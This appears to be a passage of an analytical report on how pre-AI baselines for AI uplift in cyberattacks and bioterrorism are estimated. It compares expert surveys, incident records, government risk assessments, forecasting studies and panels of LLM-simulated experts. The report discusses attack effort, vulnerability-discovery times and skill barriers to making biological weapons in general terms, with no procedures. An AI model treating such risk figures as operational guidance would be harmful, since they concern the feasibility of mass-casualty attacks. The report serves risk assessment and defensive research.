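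Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that weaponization and reconnaissance were very common bottlenecks, and that effort was spread more evenly across the phases in large data breaches than in other attacks. The first conclusion doesn't depend on SolarWinds and is what one would expect from the descriptions of the attacks. But they published no ranges, confidence ratings or minimum estimates, and they averaged the initial estimates, apparently those made before the experts read each other's work. They had two independent assessments of each of seven attacks. The differences within those pairs would be the best evidence of the method's reliability, but the averages don't show them.

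### Repeating an attack and inventing one

The experts knew how each attack had gone before they estimated the effort. The original attackers didn't know which approach would work and may have spent weeks on others that failed, and a description of the finished attack leaves out most of that work. Laboratory experiments on hindsight are another reason to expect low estimates. Asking for the minimum effort makes the problem worse, because experts then have to exclude wasted effort, and much of the effort in an unfamiliar attack may be wasted.

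Under Common Criteria, an international standard for testing security products, evaluators have for years rated the "attack potential" an attacker would need to break a product. They add up points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment. The standard's general manual, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), treats an attack as a single effort. The European rules for smartcards, set out in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, divide that effort in two. *Identification* is the effort of creating the attack and showing that it works, and it ends with a step-by-step script. *Exploitation* is the effort of a different attacker who repeats the attack on another copy of the product using that script.

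An expert who needs months to find a way in may leave a script that a less skilled person can follow in a day, so "How hard was this attack?" can have two very different true answers. The experts in the Google survey had no script, but they had an account of a route that had worked, so their task was somewhere between finding a way in and following a script. Their estimates are therefore likely to be too low as a baseline for someone planning a new kind of attack. They may be closer for someone copying a public method, though they could be too high if ready-made tools exist.

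Knowing the answer probably lowers the estimates for some phases more than others, which distorts each phase's share of the total, the result Rodriguez and colleagues mainly wanted. Most of the searching happens in reconnaissance and weaponization, so a description saves the most work in those phases. For example, if weaponization really takes 100 days and everything else another 100, its share is 50%. An expert who overlooks half the work of weaponization and none of the rest would estimate 50 days out of 150, or 33%. Since those two phases came out on top anyway, this bias makes the researchers' ranking more credible, but the published figures may understate how much effort the phases took.

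The smartcard rules don't fully count time spent on dead ends either. ENISA tells evaluators to rate the time needed for the shortest successful route, which may differ from the time they spent. But the evaluators have at least tried to break the product, typically for up to about three months. To claim that an attack would take longer than four months, they must provide analysis or measurements rather than rely on intuition. The product's developer can challenge the rating, and the certification body decides if the developer and evaluators can't agree. However, evaluators often estimate the exploitation part without carrying it out, so some of the figures are still judgements.

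The points can't replace hours in an uplift ratio. In the exploitation part, an attack that takes less than a day gets 3 points for time and one that takes more than a month gets 8, so the points less than triple while the time grows at least thirtyfold. Total scores also hide the skill barrier, which is visible only in the separate points for expertise. An attack that several experts could finish quickly may score the same as one that a layperson could manage over a few months, though AI would probably affect the two quite differently.

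Even that rating may be too coarse for software. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026), a presentation for an industry body that sets standards for secure devices, separates general expertise in analysing software from previous experience with the particular type of product. O'Donoghue also objects that evaluators apply the smartcard ratings to products the ratings were never meant for, because few other methods are accepted. The ratings concentrate on physical attacks and hardly consider attacks made up of several parts, as most of the thirteen attacks in the Google survey were.

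The imaginary Google expert presumably has plenty of general expertise, but each assessor has to imagine how much experience they have with, say, the control systems of a power grid. More importantly, the median expert at one of the world's largest technology companies is much more skilled than a typical criminal, but less specialised than the best team in an intelligence agency. The survey provides no way to convert the expert's five months into a figure for either, let alone for a novice. Rodriguez and colleagues also excluded AI tools without saying whether the expert would have the other tools of 2025 or those of the year of the attack, which are fifteen years apart for Stuxnet.

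Nobody checked the answers against a known figure, and the experts answered no seed questions. Records of real effort are rare, but some exist. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) covers the labour time needed to create a zero-day exploit, a program that uses a weakness unknown to the software's maker. It draws on a dataset of real exploits. Rodriguez and colleagues cite it as evidence that finding such a weakness can take months, but they did not test their experts against measured times.

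### Baselines from incident records

SaferAI instead based its cyberattack baselines on records of what attackers have achieved, and used experts only as reviewers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents baselines for nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each baseline covers the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a success does. The team took its figures from the security press, government agencies, police forces and security companies, and sometimes generalised from individual cases. Each risk model had a single reviewer, and the team typically accepted the changes that reviewer suggested.

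These baselines are chances of success rather than amounts of effort, and the two can look very different for the same stage. Reconnaissance took about a fifth of the resources in the Google survey. Murray and colleagues sometimes set its chance of success at 100%, because an attacker who fails at it never launches an attack, and they account for those failures by lowering the number of attempts. Both treatments are reasonable, since reconnaissance can be slow and still nearly always work, but a "pre-AI baseline" from one project can't simply replace one from the other.

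Murray and colleagues assume that an attacker must succeed at every step, so the chance that a whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances for its steps. Small errors in the same direction therefore build up. An attack with ten steps at 90% each succeeds 35% of the time, and at 85% each it succeeds 20% of the time. A reviewer looking at a single step probably could not tell 85% from 90%. A reviewer who starts from the team's numbers is also likely to stay near them, and because each model had only one reviewer, there is no second opinion to compare with to see how much this matters.

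An advantage of records is that they reflect real attackers, including any failures that somebody noticed, but they also reflect whatever tools those attackers had. Murray and colleagues define their baseline as a world where attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the easiest benchmark tasks used to calculate uplift. Yet many of their statistics come from roughly the two or three years before the report. They argue that few attackers had adopted AI by then and that the models were weak. In May 2024, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises.

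But 12.5% of 40 is five exercises, and a model that solves five may still be able to help some attackers. Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, for purposes such as researching known vulnerabilities and writing more persuasive fraudulent emails. If AI did help some attackers in those years, the baseline success rates are too high and the uplift calculated from them is too low. The error is probably small for phishing statistics from 2023, but the same procedure would be much harder to defend with incidents from 2026.

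### Estimates of how long it takes to find a vulnerability

In the early 2010s, researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm asked security experts how long a professional penetration tester would need to find a vulnerability that nobody had found yet. The experts had no successful attack in front of them, so they couldn't confuse the effort of repeating it with the effort of inventing it, as they might when asked about past attacks. The researchers used Cooke's classical model to combine the answers.

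Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012), in *Effort Estimates for Vulnerability Discovery Projects*, asked about 16 kinds of project, one for each combination of four security measures. According to the combined estimates, two weeks of testing were enough for a 50% chance of finding a severe vulnerability in any kind of project, and in some kinds one working week was enough for a 95% chance. All four measures increased the estimated effort, but none dramatically.

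A second study, *Effort Estimates on Web Application Vulnerability Discovery* (Holm, Ekstedt and Sommestad, 2013), combined 21 experts' estimates of how long a professional would need in order to be 95% certain of finding one common type of flaw in a web application. The combined estimate was 7 hours if the developers had taken none of four precautions, such as security training, and 53 hours if they had taken all four.

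These figures are strong baselines because they specify the person, the task, the hours and the chance of success. The Google averages give the effort but not the chance of success. Reaching 95% certainty can take many times as many hours as reaching an even chance, so a reader comparing only "53 hours" with "two weeks" might be comparing quite different things. However, the figures cover only finding a flaw, which is a long way from a successful attack, and they are for professionals, not novices.

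Recruitment was also looser than at Google. In March 2012, Holm invited readers of a penetration testers' mailing list to take part in a survey on web application security, with the chance of winning a $100 gift certificate (Holm 2012, *A survey on web application security*). People who answer such an invitation may not be typical of the profession. Cooke's weighting gives some protection against this, if skill on the seed questions carries over to questions about hours.

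The same group once compared experts' estimates with real attacks. For *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2012) surveyed participants in Baltic Cyber Shield, an international exercise in which a team of sixteen attackers tried to break into networks defended by six other teams. Before the exercise began, fifteen participants who already knew the layout of the networks estimated the chance that a remote code execution attack would succeed in each of eight scenarios. Only one of the scenarios occurred, and for that one a statistical model built from the experts' answers predicted that about 80% of attacks would succeed.

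The attackers succeeded in 56 of 169 attempts, or 33%. All fifteen experts had estimated at least 50% for this scenario, with an average confidence of 3.6 out of 5. An error of this size would distort estimates of AI uplift. If AI raised the success rate to 90%, a baseline of 80% would give an uplift of only 1.1, making the AI look almost useless, while a baseline of 33% would give 2.7.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the experts than it appears, because the questionnaire didn't define an attack precisely. The researchers counted attempts from network alarms and merged alarms that came from the same attacker, against the same target, within 30 seconds. An expert might instead have thought of an attack as a series of tries with adjustments in between. Holm and colleagues note that under this definition the attackers' success rate was 100%, since they broke into every type of system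 at least once, and the experts' estimate of 80% was too low. Even if each attack had shown up as only two attempts on average, the true rate would be about 66%.

Success rates also varied greatly between systems that were alike on the factors in the questionnaire, from 1 in 18 attempts on one system to 7 in 9 on another. The experts' estimate of 80% was above even the highest of these. Holm and colleagues take the variation as a sign that the questions left out important factors. The problem is greater for a question about an unspecified "company network", because those experts, unlike these participants, aren't all picturing the same system.

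The most accurate of the fifteen experts had 13 years of professional experience but rated their own expertise at only 3 out of 5, and many respondents looked better on those two measures. *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (2014), a later and much larger study, covers four cybersecurity surveys with 271 participants in total and compares their calibration with three things that organisers often use to pick experts. Here too, neither experience nor self-rated knowledge correlated significantly with calibration. Agreement with the other experts did better, with an average correlation of 0.41, which would account for about a sixth of the differences in calibration between people. So the seniority of Google's ten experts is weak evidence that they estimated well. Agreement between the two assessors of an attack would have been somewhat better evidence, if they had agreed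 before seeing each other's answers.

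## Expert surveys and case histories on barriers to biological weapons

Security professionals can estimate the effort behind attacks that investigators have documented. Biologists have few such attacks to study, so researchers have mostly asked experts how likely a biological attack or a human-caused epidemic is. That likelihood depends partly on the skill required, but also on how many people want to attempt an attack, whether they can get materials, whether the police stop them and how far the disease spreads.

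A yearly risk of 0.3% could mean one attempt a year with a 0.3% chance of success, or thirty attempts a year with a 0.01% chance each. Someone who needs a pre-AI baseline for how hard the task was therefore can't work it out from the yearly risk alone.

Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, used a Delphi study to examine the broader question. A planned analysis of biological research was to consider, among other things, whether publishing results might lower the barriers to making a weapon. Boddie and colleagues argued that the first step was to establish how likely biological weapons are to threaten national security and how much legitimate research is at risk of misuse, a kind of assessment they called "fraught with uncertainty". The misuse question is closer to a baseline, because a published result helps an attacker only if the attacker couldn't have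 managed without it.

Averages can hide how little the surveyed experts know. Johns Hopkins APL's *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) re-examines a survey that US senator Richard Lugar published in 2005, and reports tests indicating that many answers fell between 50% and 59%. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. If six experts think a risk is 2% and four write 50% because they don't know, the average is about 21%, which none of them believes.

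### The US government's bioterrorism risk assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a risk assessment that ranked 28 biological agents. The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that begins with a decision to attack and branches at every later stage. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) reports that DHS's contractor obtained the probability of each branch from "dozens of biological weapons experts". DHS then multiplied the probabilities along each path, as SaferAI later did for cyberattacks.

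DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the assessment. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008), the council recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its deficiencies. The council criticized both the questions put to the experts and what DHS did with the answers.

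At one stage the tree had 32 points at which an attacker might choose among the 28 agents, which made 896 branches. DHS asked experts for a single "input regarding known preferences of terrorists" for each agent, rather than interviewing them about every branch, and spread the answers over the tree. In *Review of BTRA Modeling*, a memorandum for the council's committee, Washburn (2008) objected that every expert might interpret that phrase differently. Washburn took it to mean the probability that attackers would choose the agent, but the wording didn't require that interpretation.

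DHS then adjusted the answers with formulas that accounted for each agent's lethality, among other factors. If an expert had already considered lethality, it would have been counted twice. Suppose an expert gives one agent twice the weight of another because it is twice as lethal. If a formula then multiplies each weight by lethality, the first agent gets four times the weight of the second. Washburn wondered whether experts who knew about the formulas should distort their answers so that the final result matched what they believed.

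The experts also had to give a probability distribution for each branch instead of a single number. Washburn thought this complicated the process for very little benefit, because the average result depends only on the average probability at each branch. This is true only if the uncertainties at different branches are independent, as they were in the DHS model. His view differs from the advice of most elicitation methods, which ask for ranges.

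When an expert estimates a novice's chance of completing each step of a task, the expert's doubts about the different steps are probably correlated. Suppose an expert thinks the chance at each of two steps is either 10% or 90%, with equal odds. The average is 50% per step, and multiplying the averages gives 25% for both steps. But if the expert is mainly unsure how capable novices are, both chances are high or both are low, and the average chance of completing both steps is 41%. With ten such steps, multiplying the averages gives 0.1%, but the correct figure is 17%. Ranges are therefore worth collecting, provided the analyst also asks whether the same doubt lies behind all of them.

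### Attackers who choose

The council's best-known objection was that DHS treated attackers' decisions as random events, like earthquakes. In a draft passage that DHS quoted, the committee wrote that the probability of a terrorist's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts would work out which option best served the attackers' aims instead of asking experts how often attackers would choose each one.

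Parnell and colleagues, all members of the committee, added that multiplying many small probabilities makes any particular attack look negligible. An analyst adds up the risks from all the paths, so this leads to an error only if the analyst assigns too little probability to the paths a purposeful attacker would prefer. If one of four approaches has a 40% chance of success and the others have 5% each, an attacker who picks at random succeeds about 14% of the time, while one who knows which is best succeeds 40% of the time.

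In its reply to the draft, DHS (2008) said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions. It also objected that the committee's alternative assumed attackers always know which choice will do the most harm, when even the government's sophisticated models couldn't always predict this. By contrast, *How PRA Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) argues that the chance of an attack may depend on information that the attacker has and the analyst lacks.

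A novice's chance in the four-approach example is therefore between 14% and 40%, depending on how well the novice can tell the approaches apart. Choosing well is part of the skill barrier, but a question about one given approach leaves it out. An expert who answers for the best approach has already made that choice for the novice.

The dispute over how to model attackers' choices matters less for a pre-AI baseline than for a forecast of attacks. The DHS experts estimated whether attackers would select a target, which depends on intent, and whether they would acquire an agent, which depends partly on ability. Modelling attackers as intelligent would improve the estimates of target selection, but it wouldn't measure how hard it was to acquire an agent.

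DHS also defended its results by citing a simpler analysis it had run in parallel, which confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. It cited risk specialists who considered it reasonable, or at worst debatable, to elicit probabilities for terrorists' decisions. Both points are fair replies to the recommendation to set the whole assessment aside, but they are weaker as evidence that the probabilities were accurate, since the two analyses could share the same mistakes.

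Even accurate rankings would have been of little use as a baseline, because measuring uplift would require absolute risks. DHS divided each agent's risk by the total for all agents, which the National Research Council criticised for hiding how large the risks were. If a new technology made every agent ten times as dangerous, the scores would stay the same. DHS answered that its senior officials wanted relative risks and that anyone could undo the division at the "push of a button".

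### The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked directly how AI would change the risk. Its 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, about 11 in biosecurity only and about 8 in laboratory biology only.

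The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. This is an unconditional forecast for 2028, so it includes the effect of whatever AI the experts expected by then, although the institute calls it the baseline. The experts would probably have given a similar figure for a world without powerful AI, because most of them expected the AI capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

The experts then gave new forecasts on the assumption that AI had reached particular capabilities:

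| Assumption | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| none | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a particular living virus | 1.25% |
| the same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening by DNA suppliers | 0.4% |

The third row shows that a forecast of risk can differ greatly from a measure of skill. If half of all non-experts could make a virus that hardly any of them could make before, their chance of success would have risen many times over, yet the median expert thought the risk would rise only about fourfold. The medians don't show whether the experts believed that other obstacles, such as a lack of people who want to make the virus, would limit the risk, or thought that many more non-experts could already make it than is commonly supposed.

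Oddly, the experts also estimated that success on a written test would raise the risk slightly more than a proven ability to make a virus. This may be because an AI with a virologist's judgement would help trained people as well as novices. But the two figures are close, and the experts may not have compared their answers.

The panel was wrong about when AI would pass the troubleshooting test. The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median respondent expected this after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists by April 2025. The institute also thought it likely that AI had reached a second capability in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

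That result undermines the 0.3% as well. Consider an expert who says the risk is 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test by early 2026. Even if the risk were zero when AI failed the test, the expert could give it at most a 20% chance of passing, since 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. Once AI had passed, the same expert should have moved to 1.5% or admitted that the test meant less than it had seemed to. (Medians for a group needn't obey this rule exactly, but they give a good idea of what its members believed.)

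A later survey suggests that expert estimates didn't change. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a similar risk in 2028, and the median was again 0.3%. The panel was different, and the definition was a little broader because it also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, the unchanged median is hard to reconcile with the earlier judgement that the risk would be five times higher if AI had a capability that it did have by the time of the later survey.

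The respondents' answers varied widely around that median. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200. If everyone had put the risk with AI at 1.5%, the implied increase would have been 300-fold for a respondent at the bottom of that range and 50% for one at the top. The 15 respondents who best predicted how beginners would do in a laboratory trial also disagreed about the risk of an epidemic, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.01% to 0.725%.

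*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert judgement. It supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus of a given complexity by 10 percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. On those assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Because skill is an explicit part of the calculation, a reader who disagrees about graduates' skill can change that one number. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave similar medians with high uncertainty. Their agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but like SaferAI's reviewers, they started from someone else's figures.

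### What past programmes show

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who study the history of biological weapons, argue that hands-on skill and organisation were the main obstacles for past state and terrorist programmes. According to a review on Eukaryote Writes Blog, Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* covers how tacit knowledge spreads and how organisations make scientific progress, then examines particular programmes. If people learn such knowledge mainly by working beside someone who has it, a programme can have the right documents and equipment and still fail. Secrecy makes this worse by limiting what colleagues can learn from one another.

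A similar criticism applies to official threat assessments. The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* faults many US assessments of research with both peaceful and harmful uses for focusing on narrow technical details and neglecting social and scientific conditions. It also says that the intelligence analysts responsible have limited and irregular contact with scientific advisers. This matters for the DHS assessment because intelligence analysts supplied some of its probabilities, and they may know a great deal about terrorists but rather little about how long it takes to become competent in a laboratory.

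Case histories have one great advantage over surveys: they record what people managed to do with real money and under real pressure, so nobody has to imagine the attacker. But there are very few of them. If five independent groups with the same chance of success all failed, that chance could still be as high as 45%, the point at which five failures in a row have a 5% probability. A handful of failures therefore rules out an easy task but does little to narrow down how hard the task is.

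The groups also differed greatly, and a failure may have more to do with the group than with the difficulty of the task. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed people with a chemical weapon in the 1990s, had money and scientifically trained members, yet its attempts at biological weapons failed. This may show that the task is hard even for trained people, but it may also show that the cult was badly run. A group that values loyalty over competence and withholds information from its own staff would struggle with any laboratory project.

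An AI model that answers technical questions might lower the skill barrier without fixing bad management. Researchers who attribute a program's failure entirely to missing skill will therefore overestimate the skill barrier and the uplift from AI, while those who attribute it entirely to management will underestimate the uplift.

Secrecy distorts the record in more than one direction. Governments classify the details of their programmes, so historians have to rely on what defectors, inspectors and prosecutors revealed. Incompetent groups are more likely to be caught, which makes the task look harder than it was for more competent ones. States generally wanted dependable weapons for military use, a more demanding goal than a single attacker might have. Their staff in the 1970s and 1980s also had older tools, so programmes from that period are poor evidence for a baseline set in 2021.

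### SecureBio's challenge

By contrast, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak and four colleagues argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (October 2026) that security specialists rely too much on attackers' inexperience. They mainly object that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from routine manual work to a senior scientist's judgement. Treating these as a single barrier makes it look higher than it is, because the routine skills are much easier to learn.

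Jia and colleagues draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience and on the number of people who already have basic skills. US institutions awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire and is a real barrier for novices, but contend that the simplest route to misuse doesn't need it.

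An earlier review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), described laboratory access, materials and a deep understanding of laboratory work as formidable barriers, which exercises in planning an attack don't test. It cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world had the necessary skills and access to materials. The US alone produces more than four times that many biology graduates in a year, but the graduate figure counts people with basic training, while the estimates cover people who could supposedly complete a specific and much harder task. Neither figure is based on observing people attempt that task.

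Someone who sides with Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel could reply that graduates are weak evidence about lone attackers. Students learn in working laboratories, from teachers who notice their mistakes, on exercises that earlier classes have completed. A beginner working in secret has none of this help, and being able to do each part of a project under supervision doesn't mean being able to finish the whole project alone. Jia and colleagues could answer that historians have mostly studied ambitious programmes, whose troubles are little guide to the difficulty of the easiest route.

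The disagreement is narrower than the word "myth" suggests. Both sides think expert judgement is scarce and slow to acquire, but they disagree about whether an attacker needs it. That depends on the details of the task, which neither side can responsibly publish. Parnell and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the technical barriers were "not insuperable", even for small groups or individuals, but they gave no figure either.

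SecureBio's article is practitioner judgement gathered without a formal protocol. Its seven authors didn't publish separate private estimates or ranges, and they answered no seed questions. The curse of knowledge may also affect their view of beginners. Their experience qualifies them well to say which skills exist and how people normally learn them, but less well to estimate how often an untrained person working alone would succeed. Parry and colleagues report that virologists' median forecast for novices without AI in a 2025 laboratory trial was 30%, while only 6.6% succeeded.

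## Do different panels give the same answer?

An estimate is repeatable if another panel would give roughly the same one, and accurate if it is close to the truth. If a second group of virologists had also forecast that 30% of novices would succeed in the trial, the forecast would have been repeatable but still four and a half times too high. Researchers can check repeatability without knowing the true answer, so for harmful tasks it is often the only check they have.

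Disagreement between panels is more informative than agreement. If two panels give very different answers, at least one must be wrong. Two panels that agree may both be right, but they may also have read the same reports, started from the same figure or misunderstood the question in the same way.

SaferAI has twice asked human experts how much AI would help cybercriminals. Both times the organisers supplied the baseline and the experts estimated the uplift from it. The results therefore show how much experts agree about uplift, but provide no direct evidence of whether they would agree about the baseline.

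### Two groups in one workshop

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop about one step of a cybercrime group's attack on a large US company, in which the group develops and deploys malicious software. The researchers invited 20 specialists in cybersecurity and AI. Eleven accepted, but two of them couldn't attend and two left after the first hour. Those who agreed to be named came from organisations such as Cisco, the French research institute Inria, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

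The organisers divided the experts into two groups, separating colleagues and putting people from the public and private sectors in each group. Both groups saw the same five exercises from Cybench, in order of difficulty. For each exercise, the experts assumed that it was the hardest one a language model could solve, and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. The organisers told them that the chance without a model was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study. The experts had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate, five to discuss it in their group and two and a half to revise it.

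These are the averages of the final estimates that Murray and colleagues published:

| Fastest human team's time on the exercise | Group A | Group B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 14 |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 9 |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 25 |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 34 |

The two groups' answers differed by an average of 16.6 points. On the hardest exercise, Group A's answer means AI nearly triples the criminals' chance of success, while Group B's means AI raises it by half. The groups agreed only on the easiest exercise, where both stayed close to the 25% they had been given.

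The published estimates for the first two exercises come from only four people in Group A and three in Group B, and those for later exercises come from three and two. Replacing one participant could have changed the gap between the groups substantially, so it is a poor guide to how much two panels of ten would differ.

Group B's two remaining members gave identical final answers on each of the last three exercises, and Group A's three members were within five points of one another on the last two. Anyone who saw only one group would have concluded that experts largely agree. The average of all five answers on the hardest exercise is 58%, 12 points from the nearest individual answer.

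Each group had settled on a different argument. Group A thought many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that the exercises were isolated puzzles, that real attacks are messier, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Both arguments are plausible, and nothing in the workshop could show which was right.

Some of this disagreement may have been about the baseline. The 25% figure gives a chance of success but doesn't describe the attacker. One member of Group A inferred that anyone with a 25% chance probably already had the skills that the easiest exercise tests. Participants also asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had and how good they were at using language models. Experts who accept the same 25% can therefore picture different attackers, with different amounts to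 gain from AI. Murray and colleagues also excluded the answers of two experts who had misinterpreted the question.

### Nine experts on ransomware

SaferAI's second study, also from 2025, covered a whole ransomware attack by criminals on a small business. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The study followed the IDEA protocol, with forecasters leading the discussion. In each round, every expert estimated ten factors, such as the number of attackers and the chance of completing a given stage, at five levels of AI capability, and gave a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. The baselines came from SaferAI's own work with incident records.

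The researchers examined whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group mean, as people might if they took their colleagues' disagreement as a reason for doubt. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the mean. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts were about as confident when their estimates were far from the mean as when they were close to it.

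A low correlation isn't necessarily a fault, because an expert who was sure of the right answer when nobody else knew it would also score badly. A high correlation doesn't show accuracy either, since all the experts might be far from the true value, as Murray and colleagues warn. In the four earlier cybersecurity surveys, agreement with colleagues was only moderately associated with better calibration.

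Experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the ransom, than about probabilities. Only the disagreement about quantities grew as the assumed AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that both patterns may be due to the scale. An expert can multiply the number of attackers by fifty, but can't raise a 60% baseline chance by more than a factor of about 1.7. Experts may therefore have agreed more on probabilities only because they had less room to disagree. Hours and dollars have no upper limit either, so panels that estimate a baseline in those units would probably differ more than panels that estimate a chance of success.

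One expert gave a figure that was a third of the supplied baseline. Taken literally, this means AI would cut the quantity by two thirds, but Murray and colleagues suspect the expert overlooked the baseline. Another expert gave the same answer for one factor at all five levels of AI capability. Nine people answering 50 questions each can be expected to make some mistakes, but an average includes those mistakes without revealing them.

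### Panels of simulated experts

*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post by SaferAI about this work, reports that the human study cost $10,000 and took eight weeks for one scenario. SaferAI had nine scenarios, so it used simulated experts for the other eight. The team gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 five descriptions of a cybersecurity professional and asked it to answer as each one.

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These estimates also varied less than the humans' and sometimes fell when the assumed AI became more capable, which makes little sense because the more capable AI could do everything the weaker one could. When the researchers combined all the factors, the human estimates sometimes gave an increase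 in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated estimates did.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated both of SaferAI's studies with simulated panels. (Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's ransomware study.) Each panel had five experts simulated by a language model, and another copy of the model summarised their answers between rounds. On the workshop's questions, a panel based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by 5.0 points on average, much less than the two human groups differed from each other. A panel based on Claude Opus 4.1 differed from Group A by 12.8 points.

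The first result is less impressive than it looks, because the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. A panel 5.0 points from Group A must have been at least 11.6 points from Group B, and any panel whose answers always fell between the two groups' would have been within 8.3 points of at least one of them. SaferAI had also compared its simulated experts with two human groups, and Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts closely matched one of them, apparently the more cautious one. So each simulated panel agreed with some human experts, but probably different ones.

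The two models were much further apart on quantities. The table shows the median final answers in the ransomware study at the highest level of AI capability:

| Quantity | Supplied baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives a rough estimate of the total number of attempts. It rises sixfold according to the humans, about fourfold according to GPT-5.1 and nearly eightyfold according to Opus 4.1. Lorenz and Fritz checked the written reasons for an explanation. Both models listed the same obstacles, such as law enforcement, about equally often, but weighted them differently.

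A second round can bring a panel closer together by moving its best answer towards a mistake, as happened with the ransom estimate. The instructions said that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment among them is $550,000. SaferAI wanted the second figure adjusted for AI, and the human experts did that. In both simulated panels, four of the five experts instead multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. The fifth member of the Opus panel started at $575,000, close to the intended baseline. After a summary described that answer as notably high, this member lowered it to $275,000 in the second round, explaining that it had been an outlier.

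(A start from $165,000 instead of $550,000 is 70% too low, the same as the largest gap that SaferAI found with its own simulated experts. That may be a coincidence, but the same ambiguity could have affected both.)

Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning, then reworded the question and asked it again. Every simulated expert's first estimate was then within 6% of $550,000. Repeating a human study like this would have required bringing nine busy people back together.

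### The case for and against simulated panels

The strongest practical argument for simulated panels is that researchers often have no human panel to use instead. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their 2026 workshop on risk modelling thought useful estimates required people who understood both AI and the field in question, and that such people are very rare. Each full run of Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware study cost $11 to $76 and took about 11 minutes, so researchers can change one assumption at a time and see how much the answer changes.

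Simulated experts have also done well on some questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz gave their panels the scores of various AI agents on three hacking benchmarks and asked them to estimate the score of an agent they had left out. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were wrong by about 5 or 6 points on average, while averaging the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. These questions work like seed questions on an adjacent subject, but the panels could see many similar scores, which nobody has for beginners attempting a harmful task without AI. The simulated experts' ranges also contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

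Some workshop participants objected that simulated experts were too new and had too little evidence behind them. Jackson and colleagues add that a model's estimates reflect its training data. If that data includes the same incident reports and articles that human experts read, a simulated panel can repeat the profession's mistakes. Agreement between the simulated and human panels is then only weak evidence that either is right.

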